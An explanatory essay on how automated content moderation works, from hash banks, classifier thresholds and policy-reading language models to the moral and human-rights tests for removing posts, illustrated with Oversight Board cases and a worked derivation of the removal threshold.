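# Moral Judgment in Automated Content Moderation

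## How automated systems decide what to remove

Content moderation is deciding whether something a person has posted online stays up, comes down, or stays up under some restriction. Social networks, video services and discussion forums each moderate according to a policy, the written rules under which they remove content. Besides removal, the definition of moderation in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Wisniak (2025) quotes in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, covers demotion (showing a post to fewer people), demonetisation and the suspension of accounts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy of the social network Bluesky has 3,014 words and Meta's has 26,298.

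Software has helped decide what to remove for many years. A 2026 post by EFF, a digital-rights organisation, describes a progression from spam filters and keyword blacklists to tools that match known abuse and terrorist images, and then to the AI that Facebook was using against extremist posts by 2017. Platforms automated more heavily during the 2020 pandemic, which cut the human workforce while the volume of posts rose, and they have kept that automation. The older tools are still in use. A large platform typically runs its tools in sequence, starting with the cheapest, because running the most capable model on every post costs too much.

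### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a man bleeding at a demonstration, with the caption "Look what the police did to him". The platform's policy forbids graphic images of injury, except in posts that condemn or report on violence. The number and order of moderation steps differ between platforms, so the process described below is a composite.

The platform first compares the photograph with material it has already ruled on. Software turns the image into a hash, a numerical representation that is hard to turn back into the picture, and looks for that hash in a bank of forbidden items. GIFCT, the industry body that runs a shared bank of terrorist material, describes two types of hash in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). A cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only the exact file, so it misses a resized copy. Locality-sensitive hashes,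 such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, are similar for similar images, so they catch altered copies. The method works well for child sexual abuse images, where context hardly ever matters. As IWF's *All-time hash data* explains, companies can block a known image without anyone having to view it again.

Near-matching is riskier elsewhere. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a false health headline. A screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top makes the same false claim, while a copy with two small word changes is true, and software has trouble identifying which difference matters. Adding an image to a bank by mistake can also cause repeated wrongful removals. In September 2020 a Colombian user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, and Meta removed it because the image had been wrongly added to one of its banks. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up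 to review such decisions, found that the cartoon broke no rule and warned that banks can amplify a single bad decision.

The demonstration photograph is new, so no hash matches, and it goes to a classifier. Engineers train this model on posts labelled with human decisions, and it returns a score for how likely a post is to break a given rule. If the photograph scores 0.72 for graphic violence, the system removes it automatically only if somebody has set the removal threshold below 0.72. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how large platforms often sort posts by score into more than two groups, with automatic action for some and human review for others. At Meta, one model makes the prediction, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers.

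If the removal threshold is 0.9, then 0.72 is too low for removal and perhaps too high to ignore, and the photograph moves on to a slower, more capable model. TikTok has built a cascade of this kind. In the version that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe, a light "router" compares each new video with a bank of representative high-risk videos and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that can also process images judges the remainder. It answers Yes or No, and the system converts the model's raw scores for those two words, *s*(Yes) and *s*(No), into a probability:

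*p* = e^*s*(Yes) / (e^*s*(Yes) + e^*s*(No))

Engineers can then set a threshold on *p* as they would for a classifier. The cascade costs about 1.5% as much as running the language model on every video. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where one model that writes descriptions of videos replaced more than 1,000 policy-specific models. A filter uses the descriptions to pick out risky videos. A smaller model then outputs either "approve" or "violation", naming the policy if there is a violation, and another model retrieves the three most similar past violations before giving its own answer.

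A person may eventually look at the photograph. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that companies largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, and give them exacting, black-and-white rules so that different people will reach the same decision. Small escalation teams weigh edge cases carefully, but they can reach only a tiny fraction of posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes models that help reviewers by highlighting the relevant clause of the policy. The reviewer's decision then becomes a label for the next round of training, so one person's reading of the exception for condemnation can affect many later photographs.

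A platform can use a model's confidence to choose which posts a person should review, provided the model is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using two models that accept written rules but return a choice and a probability instead of free text. One model's confidence was good enough to sort posts for review in several settings, though its calibration was uneven. The other model's confidence was less useful for finding errors.

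If the reviewer removes the photograph, the user can appeal, which is often the first chance to explain what the post meant. EFF wants users to be able to supply that context and human moderators to decide every appeal. Meta promises less. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), written as the company moves enforcement to newer models, keeps a right of appeal and lists appeals against disabled accounts among the decisions that people still make. Restoring one post does not fix the system that removed it. In the Colombian case, the Oversight Board also asked Meta to limit how long an image can stay in a bank after someone flags it for another review, and to publish the banks' error rates.

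### Inferring the policy or reading it

People apply the safety policy to thousands of posts, and a classifier is then trained to find whatever features best separate the posts they marked as violations from the rest. The classifier learns about the policy only from these labels and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, "never actually sees the safety policy". The policy's meaning can change when the labellers interpret it and again when the classifier generalises from their labels. Wisniak attributes many inconsistencies in automated moderation to this extra layer of interpretation.

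A policy-reading model receives the policy and the post together. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the input as three pieces of text in a row: an instruction *I*, the policy *P* and the content *C*. The model estimates

Pr(violation | *I*, *P*, *C*)

whereas a classifier estimates Pr(violation | *C*), with the policy present only through its effect on the training labels. If the platform abolishes the exception for posts that condemn violence, the team running a classifier has to collect new labels and retrain. The team running a policy-reading model deletes a sentence.

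Not every moderation system built on a language model works by applying a written policy. TikTok's ranking model learned its task mainly from labelled videos. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, learned a fixed list of harm categories. When Majumdar and colleagues put Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it still did worse than the general-purpose model Meta built it from. A model needs the right training to follow a policy it is given.

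Models that read the policy are not reliably more accurate than those that work from examples. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its policy-reading model. Majumdar and colleagues found that replacing bare category descriptions with detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that general-purpose models flagged and brought the better open models closer to the human rate. But the best model did about as well with ten past decisions per category in place of the detailed policy. Using the written policy was faster. Gemma 4, an open model, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with the examples.

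### Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI uses both kinds of model together. Its internal policy-reading model, Safety Reasoner, checks what the company's own products generate. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that anyone can download and use to check users' posts and chatbot output against their own policy.

For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that determine whether a text falls within the subject. It tunes them to miss very little relevant material, even though they also flag a good deal of harmless text. Safety Reasoner then checks the flagged texts against a detailed taxonomy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. Where a delay would spoil the product, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes afterwards if the model finds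 a violation.

A platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard puts its policy in the system instructions and each post in the user's message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the policy contain an instruction, definitions of terms, criteria separating violations from permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary. The model first writes a chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. It then gives its decision in the form the platform has specified, from a bare 0 or 1 to a rule number with a short rationale. The models handle only text, so the platform would have to submit a description of the demonstration photograph.

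Some of the guide's advice affects what a policy can express. The guide discourages words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends setting an explicit order of precedence for conflicting rules and sending unclear cases to manual review. The best length is given as 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Meta's policy would therefore have to be split into parts.

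The guide also recommends filtering posts with cheaper tools first, as OpenAI does. However, the more careful second model can't catch violations that the filter doesn't pass on. If the filter passes on 90% of violations and the second model catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 81%, and improving the second model can't raise that figure above 90%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same risk of missed violations in TikTok's router.

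### Counting errors

A wrongful removal, or false positive, takes down a post that the policy allows. A missed violation, or false negative, leaves up a post that the policy forbids. To count them, researchers compare the system's decisions with labels. Here are invented figures for 1,000 posts, of which 30 carry the label "violation":

| | Label: violation | Label: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
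| System removes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| System leaves up | 12 | 964 | 976 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of removed posts that really were violations according to the labels: 18/24, or 0.75. Recall is the share of violations that the system removed: 18/30, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low when either number is low, so a system cannot earn a good F1 by removing almost nothing or almost everything. Plain accuracy lacks that protection. The system in the table decides 98.2% of posts correctly, but a system that removed nothing at all would score 97%.

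F1 also doesn't show whether a system's errors are mostly wrongful removals or missed violations. On 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22 for the platform's own moderation system. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. (With the same policy, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.24, against 0.44 for its parent model.) Gemini's F1 was nearly three times that of the deployed system, but almost half of the posts it flagged were labeled as allowed, while Bluesky's system flagged none of those. A platform that worried mostly about wrongful removal could reasonably keep the system with the lower F1. The sample also contained only about 27 violations, or 2.7% of the posts, so a single post changes recall by nearly four percentage points.

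### Misapplied rules and bad rules

The photograph's removal could be wrong because the system misapplied the rule. The policy makes an exception for posts that condemn violence, and the system missed that the caption condemns it. The removal of the Colombian cartoon was an error of this type.

If a policy forbids every image of injury, with no exceptions, a system that removes a photograph of someone injured by police has applied the rule correctly. If the removal is still wrong, because people have good reason to show what the police did, the fault lies in the rule. Better training data will not fix that, and a more accurate model will only enforce the bad rule more thoroughly.

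Most published accuracy figures measure only how often a system misapplies its policy, so a system could score perfectly on them while enforcing a policy that nobody ought to enforce. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their posts under Bluesky's own categories. Meta compares its new systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, who apply Meta's policy. The internal test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if it matches the company's reference labels.

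Ethical judgments enter the machinery at five points:

- In the rule, policy writers decide which harms justify removing speech and which exceptions to allow.
- In the labels, reviewers decide what the rule means for a particular post.
- In the threshold, the platform decides how many wrongful removals it will accept to avoid a missed violation.
- In the choice of sanction, it decides whether a violation warrants removal, demotion or the loss of an account.
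- In the route of appeal, it decides who may contest a decision, with what evidence, and before whom.

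## What counts for and against removing a post

Seven considerations come up repeatedly when policy writers decide what to forbid, and each of them is hard to apply to some posts.

### Seven considerations, with a hard case for each

Direct harm is the least disputed reason for removal. A post that tells readers to attack a named family tonight can get people hurt, and deleting it may prevent that. It is harder to say how close the link to injury has to be. A call to burn down an empty hotel threatens no particular person, but people may be inside by the time anyone acts on it. In a decision on three posts that Meta had left up, the Oversight Board asked the company to specify that it prohibits serious threats of violence against places as well as people. The idea of harm is broader still when applied to misinformation. Campbell (2026) bases a duty to remove misinformation on harm to people's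 well-being, to democratic institutions and to the information environment, and on the harms of a bad "choice architecture", a list long enough to justify removing most false posts.

Thousands of posts can do serious damage together even when each does little alone. Before the European elections of June 2024, a German Facebook page posted an apparently AI-generated image of a blonde woman with her hand raised and text saying that Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists". In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of members held that Meta should remove the post because constantly repeating this claim about immigrants lays the foundations for violence and discrimination. A minority replied that the idea of cumulative harm is so elastic that it removes the need to show causation. The minority has a point about evidence, since nobody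 can measure how much one post with 9,000 views adds to public hostility. The majority answered that a platform works in real time with incomplete information and will act too late if it waits until violence is imminent.

An insult to someone's dignity can wrong that person even if it leads to no further harm. The account Libs of TikTok shared two videos of identifiable transgender people. One shows someone harassing a woman in a university bathroom, and the other shows a girl winning a race. Both captions used the phrase "think he's a girl". A majority of the Oversight Board let Meta keep the videos up. *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises that decision. Someone who cares only about later harm would want evidence that such posts lead to violence or discrimination. People who think the captions themselves degrade the woman and the girl don't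 need that evidence, but they have to explain why a platform should leave up so many other insults.

Speakers have an interest in saying what they think, and audiences have an interest in finding out what other people think, including people they despise. Removing a post can harm one of these interests more than the other. Confederation, a far-right alliance in Poland, used a slur for Black people in a campaign meme that drew about 170,000 views. As the Board's majority pointed out, the party could have attacked the European Union's migration pact without that word, so removal would have done little to stop it from making its case. But voters would have lost evidence of what kind of party it is, because they can judge a party by its choice of words. The minority gave more weight to voters' access to everything that parties say.

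The public interest in a post extends to people who never see it. The photograph of the man bleeding at a demonstration might lead to an inquiry into the police, which would benefit everyone that force polices. But the man may not want a photograph of himself at such a terrible moment to be published.

Treating groups equally is hard when a policy deliberately protects some more than others. Under the rules that Meta adopted in January 2025, a user may write that most migrants are thieves but may not write the same about an ethnic group. Meta's stated reason, to leave room for political argument about immigration, is respectable, but many readers will take a sentence about migrants to be about anyone who looks foreign. The Board's majority warned that tolerating all hate speech short of incitement could drive migrants and anyone who isn't white out of public discussion.

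The last consideration is the platform's complicity. Suppose a recommendation system shows a post about a false cancer cure to a million people who never searched for it. The system promoted the post because people watched it, without any employee deciding to, and the company earned money from the advertising. Does the company share responsibility for what happens to the people who believe the claim?

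### Howard's argument for a duty to moderate

The philosopher Jeffrey Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, thinks that it does. He argues that platforms have a moral duty to moderate "wrongful speech", his shorthand for speech that wrongfully harms or endangers people, such as incitement, hate speech and dangerous misinformation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company is an agent, and agents have a duty to defend others from harm when they can do so at reasonable cost.
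2. Anyone who provides a space in which others will foreseeably do wrong, and who fails to take reasonable steps against it, is complicit in the wrong.
3. Social media companies provide such a space, and they can foresee that some users will post wrongful speech there.
4. A company that amplifies wrongful speech contributes more to the wrong, so its duty to act is more stringent.
5. Some speech is harmless until a platform gathers and amplifies a great deal of it, and platforms have a duty not to create new harms in this way.

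The duty to defend others supports only a modest amount of moderation. Howard compares it to the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond. A passer-by has to help, but doesn't have to hire a network of lifeguards. Likewise, a platform has to remove wrongful speech it becomes aware of, but doesn't have to search for it.

Howard argues that platforms must look for harmful posts because they can otherwise be complicit in the harm. His examples of complicity include a parking garage company that refuses to install proper lighting and a landlord who ignores signs that a tenant is hiding trafficked children. Neither intends the crime, but both could have foreseen it and made it less likely. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger later kills someone in a fight, is not complicit, because the driver could not have foreseen the killing.

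The duty has limits. Closing every parking garage would end crime in parking garages, but the public would lose too much. Similarly, a platform would probably have to shut down to avoid hosting any wrongful speech. Howard therefore counts burdens on the public when he asks which steps are reasonable. Wrongful removals are surely among those burdens, so a platform can't fulfill its duty by removing everything that looks doubtful. However, his argument gives no way to weigh such errors across millions of posts.

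Howard suggests that amplification is anything that makes a post more visible than it would be if people could find it only by following or searching for its author. Amplification can harm people by enlarging the audience, or by filling one person's feed with abuse and crowding out the replies. When speech is harmful only in bulk, as when many people sincerely repeat doubts about climate change, Howard thinks platforms may only need to stop promoting it. In some of these cases, the users couldn't have known what the algorithm would do with their posts, and the platform is the only wrongdoer.

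Most of the argument depends on what counts as a reasonable step. Howard defines complicity as a *wrongful* contribution to someone else's wrong, so we have to know what a platform owes people before we can call it complicit. The comparison with lighting a garage makes the duty look easier to meet than it is, because lights are cheap and wrong nobody, while automated removal restricts innocent people whenever the system makes a mistake. Howard also assumes that categories such as hate speech are wrongful, and he allows that readers may disagree about what belongs in them. Someone could accept all five premises and still not know whether the "gang rape specialists" post should come down.

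### Free-speech objections and Howard's replies

One objection accepts that platforms have this moral duty but denies that the state should enforce it, either because people have a right to say and hear wrongful things or because governments would abuse the power. Howard replies that the moral duty would remain even if the objection were correct. People may have a duty to vote although no law should force them to, and officials can still urge them to vote. Similarly, users can criticise a platform that neglects moderation, advertisers can boycott it, and officials can press it to do better. Pressure from officials is the most uncomfortable of these, because a company may find it hard to tell encouragement from a threat when the government also regulates it.

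The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer argued in 2021 that the large platforms have become public forums, and that the companies that run them must therefore respect freedom of expression as a state must. Since Kramer thinks a state may not ban most hateful speech, his view implies that Facebook may not ban it either.

Howard answers that platforms routinely remove spam and sexual content that a state could not punish, and that almost nobody thinks this violates anyone's rights. A defender of Kramer might say that a ban on hateful opinions takes a side in political arguments, unlike a ban on spam. Howard's comparison with newspapers is a better reply to that objection, because opinion pages are also important to public debate and their editors routinely decide which views are worth taking seriously. Still, a newspaper selects a few articles a day, while a platform admits nearly everyone and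 then removes some of them. Howard acknowledges this difference, but he thinks the platform's role is compatible with keeping wrongful speech out.

He also asks why states should have to tolerate hate speech. Many people oppose hate speech laws because they fear what governments would do with them. Platforms can't imprison anyone, so they can consistently want platforms to ban speech they think the state should allow. This reply will not persuade Kramer, who thinks that the speech itself deserves protection, whoever restricts it.

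### Three ways to combine the considerations

People who agree on which considerations matter still have to weigh them against each other, and distress, dignity and political information have no common unit. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, call the values in such dilemmas "incommensurate".

If the platform has no policy on graphic images yet, it can leave the demonstration photograph up, put a warning screen in front of it, or remove it.

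With a fixed ranking, the platform orders the considerations and uses a lower one only if the higher ones don't decide the case. The platform must remove the photograph if protecting viewers from distress comes first, because removal protects them most completely, but must leave it up without a warning if the public interest comes first. Fixed rankings are convenient for automated systems, but they let a tiny gain on the first consideration outweigh any loss on the second.

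Adding up harms and benefits avoids that problem by giving each a number. In an invented example, 100,000 people would come across the photograph and 2,000 of them would find it seriously distressing, a harm of 3 units each. Everyone who sees it gains information about the police worth 0.2 units. With a warning screen, 60,000 people choose to look and only 200 are seriously distressed.

| Option | People who see it | Benefit | Cost | Net |
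|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 100,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Warning screen | 60,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 11,400 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best option is to leave the photograph up with no warning, but this depends heavily on the assumption that the information is worth 0.2 units per viewer. If it is worth less than 0.135, the warning screen does better, and below 0.01 the best option is removal. Nobody knows the true figure or how to measure it.

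Proportionality requires that a restriction on speech go no further than its legitimate aim requires, so the burden of justification falls on the platform rather than the speaker. Removing the photograph fails this test, because a warning screen would protect most of the people at risk and keep the photograph available. The warning screen plausibly passes, because it spares 1,800 people serious distress and the 40,000 who don't see the photograph have chosen not to look. In the sum, those 40,000 still count as a loss.

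The same photograph therefore comes down under a ranking that puts viewers first, stays up unchanged under the sum, and gets a warning screen under proportionality. Proportionality usefully makes the platform look for milder measures. But it too ends by comparing harm with expression, and it gives no scale for doing so, so two people can follow every step carefully and still disagree.

### The human-rights test

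Proportionality is part of the test for restricting speech under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant is a treaty between states and doesn't bind companies. But Meta has committed itself to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and the Oversight Board uses the Article 19 test to work out what that commitment requires.

The test starts with legality. Users must be able to find the rules and understand them well enough to adjust their behaviour, and enforcers must not have unlimited discretion. In its 2025 decision on the Polish and German posts, the Board found Meta's rules clear enough, but objected that Meta had enforced an updated version worldwide for many months while publishing it only in US English.

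The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting public order or the rights of others. Keeping advertisers happy would not qualify. The Board treats equality and non-discrimination as the aim of Meta's rules on hateful conduct.

The last tests are necessity and proportionality. The restriction has to be capable of achieving its aim and be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and its benefit has to outweigh the harm to expression. The same tests apply to the sanction, so a platform with good reason to delete a post needs a further reason to suspend the account.

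Incitement has a more specific test. Article 20 of the Covenant obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the Rabat Plan of Action, in which experts who met in Morocco in 2012 set out six factors for deciding when such speech should be a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm. They wanted a high threshold because limits on speech should remain the exception. For instance, recklessness is not enough to show intent, and a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the targeted group.

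United Nations guidance allows limits on some hate speech that falls below this threshold for incitement, provided that the limits pass the Article 19 test. The Board's members disagree about how far a platform may go. In the German and Polish cases, the majority used the six factors as a guide to risk and held that Meta could remove hate speech well before violence was likely. The minority wanted to apply the factors strictly, which would have left both posts up because neither called for anything beyond voting and discussing immigration.

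### The faked video of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album that included a short video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the video as realistic and apparently AI-generated. In it, the councillor seems to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. She never said this, and the sound didn't quite match her facial movements. The album also contained a photograph of several named women, including the councillor, at a protest against the far right. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), its caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without offering evidence.

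The councillor and another user reported the video for bullying. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and both users' appeals failed without anyone at Meta looking at the post. An automated judgment about which reports deserved attention had, in effect, decided the case. Meta's specialists examined the video only when the Board took up the second user's appeal, and they concluded that it broke no rule.

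Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the company's reasons for not removing the video. The rule against unwanted manipulated imagery protects private adults, and the councillor in the video is a public figure. The rule on hateful conduct forbids calling all or most refugees criminals, but Meta understood the video to be about the actions of some refugees. Meta also did not think the video was likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with an election, either of which would have made it removable misinformation. It decided not to label the video as AI-generated, because the video seemed to be meant as comedy and was unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter.

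The Board overturned Meta's decision on 17 September 2026. The majority held that the video accuses refugees as a group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour, which the hateful conduct rules forbid. A minority thought that the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions, not at refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove. The Board and Meta had already disagreed over the German post, which Meta left up because it was unclear whether "gang rape specialists" meant most immigrants. The Board had asked Meta to assume that such statements are about the whole group unless the user says otherwise.

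The Board agreed with Meta that the bullying rules did not require removal. On misinformation, the majority would have left the video up with a "High Risk" AI label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video, partly because Meta rarely applies the labels it has.

The video impersonates the councillor, but the majority required its removal because of what it says about refugees. This has the odd consequence that a fake by the same user in which she praised tax evasion would probably have stayed up, with a label at most.

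The video doesn't look like criminal incitement under the Rabat factors:

| Factor | What it covers | The councillor's video |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | Anti-immigration protests across the UK; counter-protesters reported threats |
| Speaker | Standing with the audience | An ordinary user, who borrowed an elected politician's face and voice |
| Intent | A purpose of inciting others | Unclear; Meta thought it was comedy |
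| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech is | A shocking claim about refugees in a realistic fake, with no call to act |
| Extent | Reach and means of distribution | Public; more than 5,000 views and more than 10 shares, counting the whole album |
| Likelihood | A reasonable probability of action against the group | No specific threat to refugees that anyone identified |

Removal therefore has to be justified under the broader Article 19 test. Legality is a minor problem because the rule was public, but Meta and the Board understood it differently, which suggests that it is less clear than it looks. Removal has a legitimate aim, which is to protect refugees' right to equal treatment and the councillor's reputation.

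Whether removal is necessary depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. A prominent label may be enough to protect the councillor's reputation, because it tells viewers that the councillor never spoke those words. Protecting refugees requires removal, because the accusation against them is just as insulting when everyone knows that the speaker is a fake. On proportionality, the user loses little, as there are many honest ways to criticise a politician who supports housing asylum seekers. That argument works only if the video is about refugees in general, which the minority denied.

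The Board decided a second case the same day, about an AI-generated video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its rule on manipulated imagery doesn't cover fabrications of what a person did. The Board overturned that decision too. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases and gave Meta 60 days to respond. Only the orders to remove the videos are binding.

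### What the public weighs

In late 2021, Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed 2,564 Americans, with quotas to match the general population, to learn how ordinary people would make such decisions. Each respondent judged 16 invented cases of misinformation, four on each of four topics. The researchers randomly varied who had posted the misinformation, that person's party and number of followers, whether the claim was false or only misleading, whether it was a repeat offence, and what harm had followed. Respondents chose whether to remove the posts or do nothing, and whether to leave the account alone, warn it, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely. The survey produced 40,845 judgments.

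| Topic | Chose to remove the posts | Chose to suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Anti-vaccination claims | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the probability of removal, averaged over all the others. Severe harm raised it by 9 percentage points compared with no harm, and a repeat offence raised it by 4. The same two features raised the probability of suspending the account by 19 and 17 points. Changing the topic from climate change denial to Holocaust denial had the largest effect on removal, adding 13 points. Who had posted the misinformation made little difference, nor did it matter much whether it was completely false or merely misleading. In the election cases, a peaceful demonstration counted as no worse than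 no consequences.

Democrats chose to remove the posts in a large majority of cases. Republicans were almost evenly split on three of the topics and mostly preferred to do nothing about climate change denial. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all chose removal. Yet neither Democrats nor Republicans were harsher towards accounts from the other party.

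Republicans may have removed fewer posts because more of them believed the claims. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the statement that the 2020 election was stolen, compared with 84% of Democrats. When Kozyreva and colleagues looked separately at respondents with accurate beliefs about each topic, the gap between the parties remained. This suggests that Republicans and Democrats also weigh free speech differently. But the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random, so this comparison can't establish what causes the gap.

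Kozyreva and colleagues describe the overall pattern as compatible with consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. The effect of severity fits that description, but the topic affected removal more than severity did, and the study didn't measure anyone's moral views. Respondents also knew exactly what harm each post had caused, which a real moderator almost never knows. The survey didn't offer a label or reduced visibility as an alternative to removal, so someone who would have preferred a label had to choose between removing the post and leaving it up. The percentages therefore can't show whether people think removal is *necessary* in the sense of Article 19.

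### Can majority opinion settle it?

A decent argument for listening to the majority is that a few unelected people at profit-making companies currently write rules for billions of users, and a policy that most users reject is unlikely to seem legitimate. Kozyreva and colleagues say that public preferences are "not the only benchmark", but that ignoring them could damage trust in moderation.

But freedom of expression exists largely to protect people with unpopular views, and they can't rely on a majority vote to protect them. A vote may also fail to protect equal treatment, since migrants and other minorities may be too few to win a vote on what others may say about them. Nor is popularity among the legitimate aims in Article 19. If 58% of respondents would remove climate change denial, that shows how Americans felt in 2021, but the 42% who would leave it up may still have the better argument.

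It is also unclear which majority should count, because Meta's policies apply across the world and Americans are unusually protective of free speech. The wording of the question also matters. When asked in general terms to choose between freedom of expression and stopping disinformation, the respondents were almost evenly divided, with 47% choosing freedom of expression. When they were shown specific posts, most chose removal on every topic.

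Public opinion is more useful for choosing among policies that would all respect everyone's rights. For example, if a platform could justify either a warning or a short suspension for a second offence, it could reasonably choose by asking its users which they prefer.

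## The removal threshold and the cost of two kinds of error

Lowering a removal threshold catches more violations but also takes down more permitted posts. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a violation compared with removing a permitted post.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks a rule, *L* the cost of leaving up a post that breaks a rule, and *R* the cost of removing one that doesn't. Both costs cover everyone affected, including the author, the audience and anyone the post might harm.

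If the platform leaves the post up, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pL*. If it removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Removal is the cheaper option when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*R*

which rearranges to

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

The removal threshold depends only on how bad a missed violation is relative to a wrongful removal. If the two are equally bad, the platform should remove any post that is more likely than not to be a violation. If a missed violation is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad, it rises to 0.9.

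The calculation can also start from the threshold. A platform with a threshold of *t* acts as if a wrongful removal were *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed violation. The photograph of the bleeding man scored 0.72, below the threshold of 0.9, so the platform did not remove it automatically. Whoever chose 0.9 treated removing a permitted photograph as nine times as bad as leaving up a forbidden one, perhaps without thinking of it that way. A threshold of 0.99 would raise the ratio from 9 to 99.

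### When a score is a probability

The rule uses a probability, but a classifier returns a score, which can stand in for a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, about 90% of the posts scoring 0.9 are violations, about 70% of those scoring 0.7, and so on. Engineers can check this by grouping a sample of labelled posts by score and counting the violations in each group. If only 60% of the posts scoring 0.9 are violations, a platform that removes them is in effect treating a wrongful removal as at most 1.5 times as bad as a missed violation.

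Training can easily produce scores that are far too high. Violations are rare, so engineers may train a classifier on a sample in which half the posts are violations. A score of 0.9 then means that posts with that score are nine times as common among violations as among permitted posts. If only one live post in 1,000 is a violation, the odds that a post with that score is a violation are 9 to 999, a probability below 1%. Engineers can rescale the scores to correct for this, but they need labelled posts from live traffic.

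A classifier can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some users. Suppose that six in seven of the posts scoring 0.9 are in English, and 95% of those are violations. The rest are in another language, and only 60% of them are violations. Across both languages, exactly 90% of the posts are violations, so an overall check would not reveal the problem. Yet at that score, 40% of removals in the second language are wrongful, compared with 5% in English.

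### What changes the two costs

*L* is roughly the harm per view, which depends on the severity of the violation, multiplied by the number of views still to come. Suppose a post would do 0.01 units of harm per view if it is a violation, and removing it wrongly would do 10 units of harm to its author. With 100 views to come, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 0.91. With 100,000 views to come, *L* is 1,000 and the threshold drops to about 0.01, so the platform should remove the post even if it is almost certainly innocent.

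Wide reach also makes a wrongful removal worse. If each reader of an innocent post gains 0.002 units from it, wrongly removing the popular post does 210 units of harm instead of 10, and the threshold is 0.17. Wide reach still justifies a lower threshold, but the reduction should be much smaller than it first seemed. A platform that counts only the harm done by popular posts will remove too many of them.

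Appeals also affect the threshold, because a wrongful removal that lasts an hour does much less harm than a permanent one. Suppose that *R* and *L* are both 10, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If appeals quickly reverse 80% of wrongful removals and reduce *R* to 1 for each of those, the average *R* falls to 2.8 and the threshold to 0.22. A platform that makes appeals slower or less reliable should require more confidence before it removes anything.

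A milder measure than removal adds a second threshold. If *R* and *L* stay at 10, and a warning screen does 1 unit of harm on a permitted post and reduces the harm of a violation from 10 to 3, the platform should leave a post alone when *p* is below 0.125, remove it when *p* is above 0.75, and use the screen in between. The photograph at 0.72, which would be removed if there were only two options, now gets a warning screen, the same result as under the proportionality test.

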